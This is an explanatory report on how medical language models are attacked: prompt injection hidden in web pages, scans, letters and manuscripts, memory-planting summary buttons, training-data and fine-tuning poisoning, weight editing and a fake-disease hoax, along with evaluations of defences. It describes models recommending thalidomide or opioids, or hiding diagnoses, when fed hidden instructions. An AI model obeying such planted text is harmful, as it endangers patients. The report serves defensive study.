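Security specialists distinguish between direct and indirect prompt injection. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (2026), a review for health systems, describes direct injection as a user's prompt changing the model's behaviour. In indirect injection, the instruction comes from outside material, usually without the user's knowledge.

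The owner of a web page, or someone commenting on it, can put an instruction in code that browsers do not display, so human visitors do not see it. An AI system that fetches the page may read the page's code, or text extracted from it, and pass the instruction to the model.

A file can contain an instruction in white text on a white background, or in faint text beside a scan. The doctor sees an ordinary document, but the model also receives the instruction. Hospitals routinely receive letters and images from outside, sometimes on a disc that a patient brings from another clinic.

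A malicious browser add-on changes the user's message after the user has written it and before it reaches the company that runs the model. The user sees only the original question.

Many assistants keep a memory of facts about their users, such as a preference for short answers, and add these facts to the input of later conversations. If a hidden instruction gets into this memory, the assistant may treat it as the user's own preference weeks later.

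### Twelve patients and a hidden sales pitch

The best-known medical test simulates the browser route. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, wrote 12 scenarios in which a patient describes a problem and asks what to take, and an attacker wants the model to recommend an unsuitable substance. The mildest scenarios involved red ginseng for diabetes or high blood pressure. The most dangerous included oxycodone, an opioid, for a tension headache, and thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy.

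Each conversation had six turns. The researchers' software added the hidden instruction at the third, when the patient asked for a treatment. The researchers counted the attack as successful if the model made an unsafe recommendation at the fourth turn, and checked at the sixth whether it maintained that recommendation. They ran every scenario three times on each of three lightweight models, with and without the instruction, for a total of 108 injected conversations and 108 controls.

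| Model | Unsafe recommendation | Still present at the last turn |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36 of 36 | 30 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 30 of 36 | 14 of 36 |
| All three | 102 of 108 (94.4%) | 75 of 108 (69.4%) |

The controls produced four unsafe recommendations in 108 conversations, so the injection clearly caused nearly all the others. Its effect on persistence is less certain for opioids, because half of the injected conversations still contained the bad recommendation at the last turn, but so did 10 of the 36 controls, in a mild form. The effect was much clearer for ginseng, where the recommendation persisted in 41 of 45 conversations.

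All six failed attacks were against Claude 3 Haiku. It refused to recommend thalidomide in all three attempts and resisted three of the six attempts to make it recommend oxycodone for a severe cough.

Lee and colleagues then tried the thalidomide scenario on three flagship models, using a refined attack that added hidden instructions to the patient's first message. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug in five of five conversations each, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in four of five. In the other conversation, Claude began to show the injection's influence and then corrected itself. None of the 15 controls produced an unsafe recommendation.

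### What the 94% figure can support

The attacker in this study could alter the patient's message, which is a strong form of access. In practice, this might require malicious software in the patient's browser, which could perhaps also rewrite the answer on the screen without manipulating the model. The study shows how models behave once an attacker controls the user's message, but it does not estimate how often an attacker could gain that control.

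The samples are also small. The 108 injected conversations cover 12 medical situations, each repeated nine times. The flagship test covers one situation, and five successes in five attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 48%.

For the five most dangerous scenarios in the main test, the injections combined a hidden instruction with invented meta-analyses or guideline excerpts. The study cannot separate the effects of the instruction from those of the fake evidence, which might have changed a model's advice even if the model did not follow the instruction.

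The paper also appears to have swapped its totals for the "high" and "extremely high" harm groups. It reports 42 successes in 45 conversations for the high group and 33 in 36 for the extremely high group. But its table lists four scenarios in the high group, which makes 36 conversations, and five in the extremely high group, which makes 45. Claude 3 Haiku's six failures are consistent with the corrected totals. The correction raises the success rate for the extremely high group only slightly, from 91.7% to 93.3%.

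### The same trick in a retrieved document

An attacker who can only publish or upload documents has a harder task. *MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) tested 13 openly available models on 67 cases where the hostile instruction was in the user's question and 64 where it was in a retrieved document. A language model scored the harm in each answer from 0 to 4. Severe harm means a score of at least 3, while the benchmark's attack success rate counts every answer scoring at least 2.

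| Model | Severe harm, instruction in question | Severe harm, instruction in document | Attack success, instruction in document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68.7% | 1.6% | 59.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 65.7% | 7.8% | 53.1% |
| MedGemma 27B | 67.2% | 26.6% | 56.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 86.6% | 37.5% | 59.4% |
| Meditron 70B | 94.0% | 53.1% | 81.2% |
| MMed-Llama 3 8B | 94.0% | 64.1% | 92.2% |

Every model did better when the instruction was in a document than when it was given directly. The position of the instruction may not explain the whole difference, because the direct cases came from medical exam questions and the indirect ones from questions about research papers. The unsafe rates are probably also too high, because about 27% of the judge's verdicts across the whole experiment were in an invalid format, and the main results count all of those as unsafe.

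The last two columns show why the definition of success matters. Qwen2.5 32B and Llama 3.1 70B had the same attack success rate for documents, 59.4%, but Llama's answers were severely harmful more than 20 times as often. A hospital that compared only the attack success rates would miss this difference. Meditron and MMed-Llama, both adapted for medicine, were among the worst performers.

The model always received the hostile document, as in Amirshahi and colleagues' tests, so the rates do not measure how often a search component would retrieve it.

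### Instructions inside scans and letters

Models that interpret images can also read words in them. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) gave four models 18 medical images, each showing a confirmed cancer, and added instructions to report that the organ looked healthy. The share of answers that missed the cancer rose from 22% to 89% for GPT-4o, from 41% to 92% for Reka Core, from 35% to 70% for Claude 3 Opus and from 17% to 57% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

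Those averages include both instructions typed into the prompt and instructions written into images. In images, tiny or faint text worked about as well as obvious text on GPT-4o and Reka Core. Faint text worked less well on the Claude models, perhaps because they could not read it.

Text added to video can also mislead a model. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro's average accuracy fell from 80% to 50% when text was shown throughout surgical clips. In the bleeding tests, the text was a false caption about whether the patient was bleeding, which is closer to misleading evidence than to a command.

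A missing line in a summary is harder to notice than a missed tumour in an image, which a radiologist could catch by looking. Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026), in *What the model knows but does not say*, asked Gemma 3 27B to summarise the main illnesses in 50 real discharge letters. They added an instruction, disguised as a hospital style guide, to write only a short, reassuring paragraph. In one example, the manipulated summary mentioned no illness at all, although the original summary had named a kidney cancer.

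Two physicians then read a sample of the answers without the letters, and flagged almost none of the ones that were missing diagnoses. They were in much the same position as a busy doctor who relies on a summary instead of reading the letter. A physician who could see the letter would presumably have done better.

In a second task, the hidden instruction told the model to favour the blood-pressure drug nifedipine while sounding neutral. The model recommended nifedipine in 35 or 50 of the 50 cases, depending on how the researchers delivered the instruction, and in none without it. Nifedipine is a real treatment, so a single recommendation would look unremarkable. The manipulation becomes visible only across many answers or in a paired test.

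Hauke and colleagues also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. An LLM judge that read these translations flagged 45 to 49 of the 50 manipulated summaries, depending on the delivery method, but only 7 of the 50 answers in the most effective version of the drug attack.

### White text in medical papers

In 2025, readers found instructions in white text in papers on a preprint server, where researchers post work before peer review. The text urged AI systems to review the papers favourably. Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection*, tested whether such instructions work. They gave 180 manuscripts on heart disease and intensive care to four models and recorded whether each model recommended acceptance or rejection. Then they hid an instruction to recommend the opposite.

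The models reversed their recommendation in 608 of 720 cases (84.4%). DeepSeek-V3 did so every time, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 97.8% of cases, GPT-4 in 82.8% and Claude Opus 4 in 57.2%. Even when told to disregard any recommendation inside the manuscript, the models reversed their own in 553 of 720 cases (76.8%). With this warning, DeepSeek pointed out the hidden text in 61.1% of manuscripts but still changed its recommendation in 99.4%. In earlier tests, models that noticed conflicting medical evidence often failed in the same way.

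The study did not rerun the models without the hidden text, so it cannot show how often their verdicts would have changed anyway. Chance probably doesn't explain DeepSeek's results, since it initially accepted 98.3% of the papers and then rejected all of those when the hidden text was added. The study tested journal verdicts rather than medical advice, but a summariser that retrieves the same paper could receive the same hidden text. Someone selling a treatment would benefit from an instruction to praise the strengths of a paper about it and ignore the weaknesses.

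### Would a second opinion help?

Some medical systems use several AI agents that discuss a case before deciding. *The Model Knows Better* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) measured how often adding one hostile passage to a patient record changed a correct decision to the attacker's choice. With Llama 3.3 70B, the attacks succeeded in 52.2% of cases against a single model and 60.9% against a team called MDAgents. With the newer Qwen3.8 27B, they succeeded in 28.7% of cases against a single model, 26.8% against MDAgents and 21.7% against another team design, MedAgents.

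Discussion helps when one agent makes a mistake that the others can correct. Here every agent read the same altered record, and most often made the same mistake. However, only two of the eight attacks gave the model an instruction. The other six used persuasion, so these averages mostly measure the effect of misleading evidence.

Existing defences stopped both attacks that gave instructions, but a note citing expert consensus still succeeded in 31% of cases with Qwen and 44% with Llama. When the researchers asked a model that had followed a hostile passage to check it separately against the patient's symptoms and test results, the model rejected the passage in 84% to 89% of cases. The model had enough medical knowledge to spot the problem but did not use that knowledge while making the decision.

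Qwen3.8 is the most recent model in these medical studies. The newest leading commercial models tested are GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, all from 2025, so the results may not hold for the assistants that patients use at the end of 2026.

### What people hide on the web

Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses for phrases typical of prompt injection to find out whether anyone uses it outside experiments. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Two other sources brought the total to 15,387 injections. About 70% were in parts of the page that browsers do not display.

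Many of the injections served purposes other than deceiving patients. Some site owners wanted to stop AI systems from copying their content, or to find out whether a visitor was a machine. About 1,500 injections tried to improve somebody's reputation. Google ran a similar search and reported in April 2026 that it had found mostly pranks, self-promotion and attempts to keep AI systems away, with little sophistication. However, the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

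The injections on real pages also worked poorly. In 5,200 trials on 13 models, Khodayari and colleagues found that models followed them at most 8% of the time, and around 1% or less when the input preserved the page's structure. That is far below the 94% that Lee and colleagues found when they tailored each injection to the conversation and put it in the user's message. But both web searches looked for familiar phrases, so they could have missed a hidden instruction that resembled clinical guidance.

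### Buttons that plant a memory

In February 2026, Microsoft described a commercial use of prompt injection. Many websites now have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the visitor's AI assistant with a request already filled in. Some of these requests also include instructions to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future.

Microsoft's researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different hidden prompts from 31 companies. Several involved health or financial sites. One health service's link asked the assistant to summarise an article and to treat the service as a source of expertise from then on. All the companies were real businesses, not hackers or scammers, and free tools made the links easy to add. The security writer Schneier (2026), in *Manipulating AI Summarization Features*, calls this the AI version of search-engine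 optimisation and predicts that it will be "big business".

The finding is good evidence that ordinary businesses are trying to influence AI assistants, but it does not show how often they succeed. Microsoft did not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the instruction, or whether any later answer changed, and it did not identify any patient who had been harmed. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviours people had reported in its own Copilot no longer occurred.

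Still, even slight commercial influence can affect medical answers. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports that, across 12 models, a clearly labelled advertisement with no hidden instruction raised the share of answers choosing the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. A planted memory would have no such label. Suppose a patient clicks the button on a clinic's article about back pain and asks the assistant a month later whether to have surgery. The assistant might rely on the clinic's pages without saying anything false. A red team that starts every test with an empty memory would miss this.

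## Can false medical claims be planted in training data and the published literature?

A falsehood in a model's training data could affect everyone who uses the model, whereas a memory planted through a website button affects only one person's assistant. The falsehood could also outlast the web page it came from. In experiments, researchers have used false training data to make models give more harmful medical answers, while the models' scores on medical exams barely changed. The evidence is strongest for attackers who can retrain or edit a model themselves, and weaker for those who can only publish on the web.

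Developers train a language model on a corpus, a huge collection of text that comes largely from the web. Anyone who can publish a page, or comment on one, might get text into the corpus. A hospital or company may then fine-tune the model, training it further on a much smaller set of examples. Someone who controls those examples can change how the model behaves. So can someone who edits the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine each answer. An attacker can also publish fake research, which a model may absorb in training or find later with a search.

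An investigator can at least read a retrieved document that misled a model, but has no such document to check when the model learned the falsehood in training.

### One token in 100,000

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular public corpus. They used GPT-3.5 to write fake medical articles, replaced some of the training text with them, and trained small models on the result. According to NYU Langone, the researchers' hospital, one fabricated study was about the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia.

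In the first models, fake articles supplied 0.5% or 1% of the training text. TechSpot reports that these models wrote more harmful text about the targeted topics and about unrelated medical subjects. The researchers then tested smaller shares. The smallest that significantly raised the rate of harmful answers was 0.001% of the tokens (words or parts of words).

Even that small share is a lot of text, because the corpus is so large. The model had 4 billion parameters (or weights) and was trained on 104.7 billion tokens, so 0.001% is about a million tokens. At an average of 600 tokens each, that is roughly 1,750 fake articles. The team had generated 50,000 fake articles for less than $100.

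*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, puts the rise in harmful answers at 4.8%, while TechSpot writes that over 7% of the answers contained incorrect information. Both figures can be correct, since the first is an increase and the second a total. Either way, the effect was small, and a tester would probably have to read hundreds of answers from both a clean and a poisoned model to be sure of it.

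Standard tests did not reveal the poisoning, as the poisoned models performed about as well as the clean ones on all five medical benchmarks. This is again partly because the target was small, but the size of the models probably contributed too. Models this small tend to score little better than guessing on medical exams, so their scores have little room to fall.

The team tried three fixes: telling the model to follow evidence-based medicine, giving it relevant abstracts from the medical database PubMed, and fine-tuning it on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None significantly reduced the harmful answers. However, these models hadn't been trained to follow instructions, so they were poorly equipped to use the prompt or the abstracts, and a chatbot with that training might do better.

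### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues had more success with screening a model's answers after it has written them. The screen uses a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between concepts, such as a drug and a disease it may treat. Their graph held 21,706 concepts and 416,302 links, which software had extracted from medical papers.

GPT-4 first breaks an answer into simple claims, each with two concepts and a relationship. Another model matches the concepts to the closest entries in the graph. The screen flags a claim if the graph doesn't link its concepts by that relationship. For example, it would flag "aspirin treats haemorrhagic stroke" because the graph has no treatment link between aspirin and bleeding in the brain. The screen also handles negatives, so it accepts that aspirin does *not* treat such a stroke.

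The screen caught 91.9% of the harmful passages, and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* gives the screen's overall accuracy as 78.1%. Together, these figures imply that about 71% of the test passages were harmful and that the screen flagged more than half of the harmless ones. In a hospital where 5% of passages were harmful, a screen with the same error rates would raise more than eleven false alarms for every real one, and doctors would soon learn to ignore it.

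Checking claims against a graph also has gaps. An older graph would have no link for a true statement about a drug released last month. A claim made of two concepts and a relationship has no obvious place for a dose, yet wrong numerical thresholds were among the most effective falsehoods in MedMisBench.

### Does a bigger model need more poison?

TechSpot quotes an estimate from Alber's team that a similar attack on Llama 2, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 fake articles. This assumes that the attacker has to poison a fixed share of the corpus. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that success may depend on the number of poisoned documents instead.

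The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

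The documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and to write normally otherwise, so the experiment did not test medical misinformation. Anthropic cautions that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the effect would persist after the safety training that models receive before release.

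The number may not carry over to medicine, because a false claim about a vaccine has to compete with all the accurate text about it, whereas hardly anything else in a corpus teaches a model what to do after an odd trigger phrase. The Pile contains over 14 million references to the 60 medical topics that Alber's team studied. Names of specific drugs were among the rarest of these terms, so a few hundred documents might be enough for an obscure drug but far too few for high blood pressure, though neither study tested this.

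### Getting past the filters

Both teams put their documents straight into the training data. A real attacker would have to get them past the software that collects and cleans web pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely comments posted on other people's websites are to get through.

Graf and colleagues found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages they sampled from Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web. When they simulated planted comments, 71.9% survived the conversion of pages into plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters for format, language and quality. Multiplying the three rates gives about a 0.13% chance per page that an attacker could get a comment into the corpus. Planting 250 poisoned documents would therefore mean trying roughly 190,000 pages, which they consider feasible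 with automated commenting. They did not post anything on real sites, where spam defences could make the attack harder.

Graf and colleagues then trained models on text that favoured one brand over a rival, including Pfizer's vaccine over Moderna's. When the planted text made up 0.001% of the tokens, their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the favoured brand 63.7% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. Fine-tuning the models to behave like chatbots removed most of the difference, bringing the rates to 53.6% and 51.3%. The bias also faded more in larger models than in smaller ones.

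That is fairly reassuring about commercial chatbots, which go through much more training of this sort. It seems to conflict with Alber's result, where fine-tuning did not significantly help, but the two teams measured different things, and a preference between two brands may be easier to train away than a false claim about a treatment.

### Retraining a model that already works

An attacker who controls fine-tuning does not have to worry about crawlers, filters or later training. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 1,000 hospital discharge notes and tested them on about 200 others. The poisoned examples trained the models to advise against COVID-19 vaccination, prescribe a dangerous drug combination and order unnecessary scans. For comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned each model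 on clean answers to the same notes.

| Model and fine-tuning data | Recommended the vaccine | Recommended the dangerous drugs | Recommended an MRI scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, clean | 99.5% | 0.5% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4o, poisoned | 20.4% | 60.2% | 97.0% |
| GPT-4, clean | 99.5% | 1.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4, poisoned | 2.5% | 77.1% | 85.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, clean | 100.0% | 5.5% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, poisoned | 12.9% | 94.5% | 98.0% |

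The models also learned to justify the bad advice, for example by explaining how a vaccine might worsen a patient's illness.

Yang and colleagues tested versions of GPT-4o on three standard benchmarks and concluded that the poisoning had little or no effect on general medical ability. That is broadly right, though some scores dropped. On PubMedQA, which asks questions about research abstracts, the model with the poisoned drug advice scored 61.2% and its clean counterpart 67.7%, a gap too large to be explained by chance. But a hospital would not have the clean counterpart for comparison, and 61.2% alone would not look suspicious, because another clean model scored 61.6%.

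These poisoned models misbehaved without a secret trigger, so a direct question about vaccination would have exposed them immediately. The tester would still need to know what a normal answer looks like. Before any fine-tuning, GPT-4 recommended the vaccine for every patient and Llama 2 70B for only 8%, so a tester could easily have mistaken an unmodified Llama 2 for a poisoned model.

The attack needed a large share of poisoned examples. Its effect grew with that share, and for CT scans and X-rays it levelled off only at about 75%. Souly and colleagues, by contrast, found that in fine-tuning too, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the share. The trigger may explain the difference. It lets a model learn one behaviour for ordinary questions and another for marked ones, whereas the clean and poisoned examples in Yang's mixed datasets gave conflicting answers to the same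 sort of question. Someone who slips a few poisoned examples into a hospital's dataset may therefore achieve little without a trigger. A more likely attack is to poison a whole model and offer it for download.

Yang and colleagues looked for signs of tampering and found that poisoned versions of Llama 3.3 tended to have larger changes in their weights, but a buyer with nothing to compare them to could not tell what was normal. Rewording the questions lowered the success rate of the fine-tuning attack on GPT-4o by about 43 percentage points on average. When the researchers included reworded questions in the poisoned training data, the drop shrank to about 10 points for GPT-4o and disappeared for Llama.

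### Editing a single fact

A year earlier, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) had shown in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* that an attacker with access to a model's weights could plant false claims without poisoning its training data. Their method treats one layer of the model as a store of associations, in which a term such as "insulin" retrieves what the model has learned about insulin. They calculated how to change the layer so that the term would retrieve something false, such as that insulin treats low blood sugar, when it actually lowers blood sugar further.

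The edit altered about 1.1% of the model's weights. Han and colleagues tested it with 1,025 false biomedical statements and found that the model also produced the falsehoods when the prompt was reworded or asked about the subject in another way. The model's ability to predict ordinary text, a common measure of general performance, did not change.

These were small, openly available models, and the method requires changing their weights, so it does not threaten a chatbot whose developer keeps the weights private. The risk is to hospitals that download open models to keep patient data on their own computers, and these hospitals need to know who has handled the model before them.

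### A disease invented for chatbots

Publishing fake research requires no access to a model. In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented "bixonimania", an eye condition supposedly caused by screens. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that they published two blog posts and uploaded two papers to a preprint server.

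The papers contained many warning signs. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the acknowledgements thanked colleagues at the Starship Enterprise, and at least one paper included the sentence "This entire paper is made up". The second paper, Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep's *Bixonimania* (2024), has "an r-BS design" in its title. Its abstract describes exposing people to blue light of 500 to 700 nanometres, although that range runs from green to red.

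By April 2024 chatbots were repeating the claim. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of these answers were to questions about bixonimania by name, and others were to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light.

The preprints also misled people. Three researchers in India cited them in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, according to Legal Insurrection's *Bixonimania* (2026). *Cureus* retracted the article after *Nature* contacted the journal. Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* quotes the retraction notice, which identifies "three irrelevant references, including one reference to a fictitious disease".

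*Nature* reported the experiment in April 2026. Shortly before, ChatGPT had told the magazine that the condition was probably made up, and a few days later that it was real. OpenAI replied that its technology had become better at giving accurate medical information. The preprint server withdrew the second paper on 10 April 2026, 23 months after posting it.

Journals have published reports of invented diseases. In August 2025, the journal *Medicine* retracted a report of a man with his heart in his abdomen, which originated in an April Fools' joke, according to The Scientist's *Tin Man Syndrome Paper Retracted, Author Admits to Fake Report*. Subtler fakes are even harder to catch. In *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), two doctoral candidates in medicine mostly failed to find two altered texts in a pool of 200.

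### Did the fake papers cause the answers?

The experiment had no control, such as a second invented disease that the team never published. Chatbots sometimes play along with a made-up word in a question, and Copilot's remark about an intriguing and rare condition is vague enough that it might have appeared without the fake papers. Gemini's answer is better evidence because it mentioned blue light, a detail from the hoax that nobody would guess from the name.

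The questions about eyelids provide the most convincing evidence. If a user describes symptoms and a chatbot replies with a word that the researchers coined, we don't need a control group to conclude that the word came from their texts or from pages that repeated them. But a few examples can't show how often this happened, and the published accounts don't report how many questions people asked or how many answers mentioned the disease.

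Outsiders also cannot tell whether the chatbots learned the claim in training or found it with a web search, though the speed suggests a search. Developers usually finish collecting training data months before they release a model, yet the chatbots were repeating the claim within weeks, and the April answers predate the second preprint, which appeared on 6 May. The distinction matters because removing a page from a search index stops a system from retrieving it, but a falsehood in the model's weights may remain until the developer retrains the model.

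Repeating the test with bixonimania can't settle the question, because the made-up disease now has a Wikipedia page and news coverage calling it a hoax. In a better experiment, researchers would invent several diseases, publish papers about a random half of them, and ask chatbots the same questions about all of them, with web search on and then off.

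## What stands between a manipulated answer and a patient?

A manipulated answer usually has to get past several barriers before it harms a patient, and tests have found large gaps in most of them. The most dependable barriers are fixed limits on what the software can do, such as a ban on renewing opioids, because they work even if nobody notices the manipulation. These limits offer no protection when the system only gives advice, which leaves the doctor who reads it as the last barrier. In one randomised trial, doctors who received some wrong AI advice did clearly worse than those who received only correct advice, although all had taken a 20-hour course on using AI.

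*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* recommends independent layers of security, so that one can fail without compromising the whole system. Suppose three barriers each stop 80% of bad answers. If they fail independently, 0.8% get past all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they all fail on the same answers, 20% get through. A filter, a model and a tired doctor might all miss the same false claim because it sounds reasonable and comes with a citation.

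In the earlier example, someone has published an invented trial report saying a drug is safe in pregnancy, and a doctor with a pregnant patient is about to ask a summariser about the drug.

### Choosing the sources

A summariser can't repeat a report that its search doesn't find. OpenEvidence, a question-answering service for doctors, searches a curated collection and cites the sources it uses. The company reports that more than 40% of US physicians, about 400,000 people, consult it daily, a figure given in the systematic review *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*.

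The references seem to be real. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, examined all 4,979 citations the service returned for 150 prompts. They confirmed no fabricated references and found attribution errors in three abstracts. But the answers averaged about 33 citations each, more than most doctors would open, and the researchers did not check whether the references supported the answers. The systematic review lists errors of interpretation among the platform's limitations, even where the citations were accurate.

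Curation would probably keep out a blog post about the pregnancy drug. It is less useful against a false report in a journal, and peer review does not always catch those, as the *Cureus* article that cited bixonimania showed. Curation would also let through an abstract with spin, because the trial it describes is real.

In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) tested whether stray remarks could sway OpenEvidence. They took 60 short cases from an earlier test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, and asked OpenEvidence how urgently each patient needed care. Each case came in 16 versions, giving 960 prompts. Some versions included an anchoring statement, a remark that might pull the reader toward a conclusion, such as a relative's opinion that the symptoms are nothing serious. Such remarks had swayed ChatGPT Health in the earlier test.

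Anchoring statements did not detectably change OpenEvidence's recommendations. The odds ratio was 1.08 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 1.88), where 1 means no effect, so a moderate effect in either direction is still possible.

The result is reassuring about misleading comments in a question, but it does not show what would happen if the search returned a false document. The systematic review covers 11 studies, up to January 2026. Its abstract describes their findings on accuracy, citations and clinical decisions, but mentions no attempt to plant a document or hidden instruction. A hospital could not use such findings to judge how the service would handle an attack.

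### Warning the model

If the false report gets into the model's input, a warning from the operator might still help. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of such a warning in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*. They used 300 simulated patient cases, each containing one invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or medical condition. Six models answered each case three times, once with their usual settings, once with a warning and once with their randomness set to zero, which produced 5,400 answers.

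The warning was a single line telling the model that the information might be inaccurate, according to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*. The researchers counted an answer as an error if the model elaborated on the invented detail, for example by explaining how to treat a disease that doesn't exist.

| | Errors without the warning | Errors with the warning |
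|---|---|---|
| Average of six models | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4o, the best performer | 53% | 23% |

Removing the randomness made no significant difference. The warning cut errors by a third on average, and by more than half for GPT-4o. Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, told Mount Sinai that it cut errors "nearly in half", which overstates the average. With the warning, even GPT-4o elaborated on an invented detail in almost one case in four.

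Warnings made less difference in MedCounterFact and in the test with hidden text in medical manuscripts. An invented disease may be a fairly easy case, because the name is unfamiliar and a reminder could be enough to stop the model from accepting it. The false pregnancy report contains a real drug and a real outcome, and a general warning would not identify which of the model's sources is unreliable.

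### Filters before and after the model

Software can also screen documents before the model reads them. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* proposes checking inputs for known attack patterns but doesn't measure how well this works. In tests by Sakib and colleagues, existing defences stopped the injected instructions but often failed against a note citing expert consensus. The pregnancy report contains no instruction either, so it would probably get past these defences too.

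An output filter has to compare the answer with something other than the document that misled the model. The knowledge-graph screen does this, although it would raise many false alarms in a hospital. Another language model could also check the answer, but it may make the same mistake if it is given the same false report. A separate check against the patient's own symptoms and test results, like the one Sakib and colleagues tried, is more promising.

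For systems that can take actions, the same viewpoint recommends that separate software check the model's permissions before it changes a record or contacts another system. This check doesn't depend on whether the model's reasoning is sound.

### Unsafe text and unsafe action

A dispute in Utah shows why such a gate matters. In January 2026 the state began a pilot in which Doctronic, a telehealth company, uses AI to renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The security firm Mindgard tested Doctronic's public chatbot that month and got it to give dangerous advice. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* reports that the chatbot tripled the usual dose of OxyContin (a brand of the opioid oxycodone), recommended methamphetamine as a treatment, and repeated false claims about vaccines.

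Doctronic replied that Mindgard had tested a different system from the one in the pilot. In MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot*, co-chief executive Matt Pavelle says the Utah version takes medications from the patient's records and can only renew existing prescriptions. It checks doses against outside databases and works from a fixed list of about 190 drugs, which excludes controlled substances such as OxyContin. Pavelle argues that someone might talk the chatbot into promising a forbidden drug, but the promise would not produce a prescription.

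That answers the OxyContin example well. If the permitted drugs are fixed in ordinary code, as Pavelle describes, fooling the model cannot add one. Security specialists call this least privilege, which means giving a system only the permissions it needs. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, told MedCity News that his firm could not prove or disprove that a separate version of the chatbot existed. So the test did not show that anyone could obtain a dangerous prescription through the pilot.

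But text can cause harm without a prescription. A patient who asks the public chatbot about a dose might act on the answer. Axios adds that a malicious user could influence medical summaries. Pavelle replied that all of Doctronic's programmes exclude OxyContin, whatever appears in a "generated note". The exclusion does not correct the note, however, and a doctor elsewhere who relied on the note could prescribe drugs that the programmes exclude.

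Mindgard's testers manipulated their own conversation, and Pavelle says this didn't affect other users. To harm someone else, an attacker would need another route, perhaps through the patient's records or the guidelines the system follows.

The state mostly sided with the company. An update in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, from about three months into the pilot, acknowledges that an outside red-teaming report found potential vulnerabilities "under adversarial usage". But it concludes that the guardrails "substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users", a group that doesn't include attackers. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident, but a doctor or other licensed practitioner still had to authorise every renewal at that point, so the clean record is weak evidence of how the AI would perform alone.

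### Permitted drugs can also be dangerous

Even a permitted drug at the usual dose can be wrong for a particular patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list of permitted drugs. It also proposed extra questions before each renewal of three drugs that prevent blood clots, including apixaban. The system would have to refer the request to a doctor if the patient reported unusual bruising or had recently started taking aspirin.

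The system is allowed to renew apixaban at the old dose, but doing so could seriously injure a patient who is already bleeding. A red team would learn more by trying to get the system to renew a prescription it would otherwise refer to a doctor than by asking it for opioids. The team's paired test would record whether the system still made the referral.

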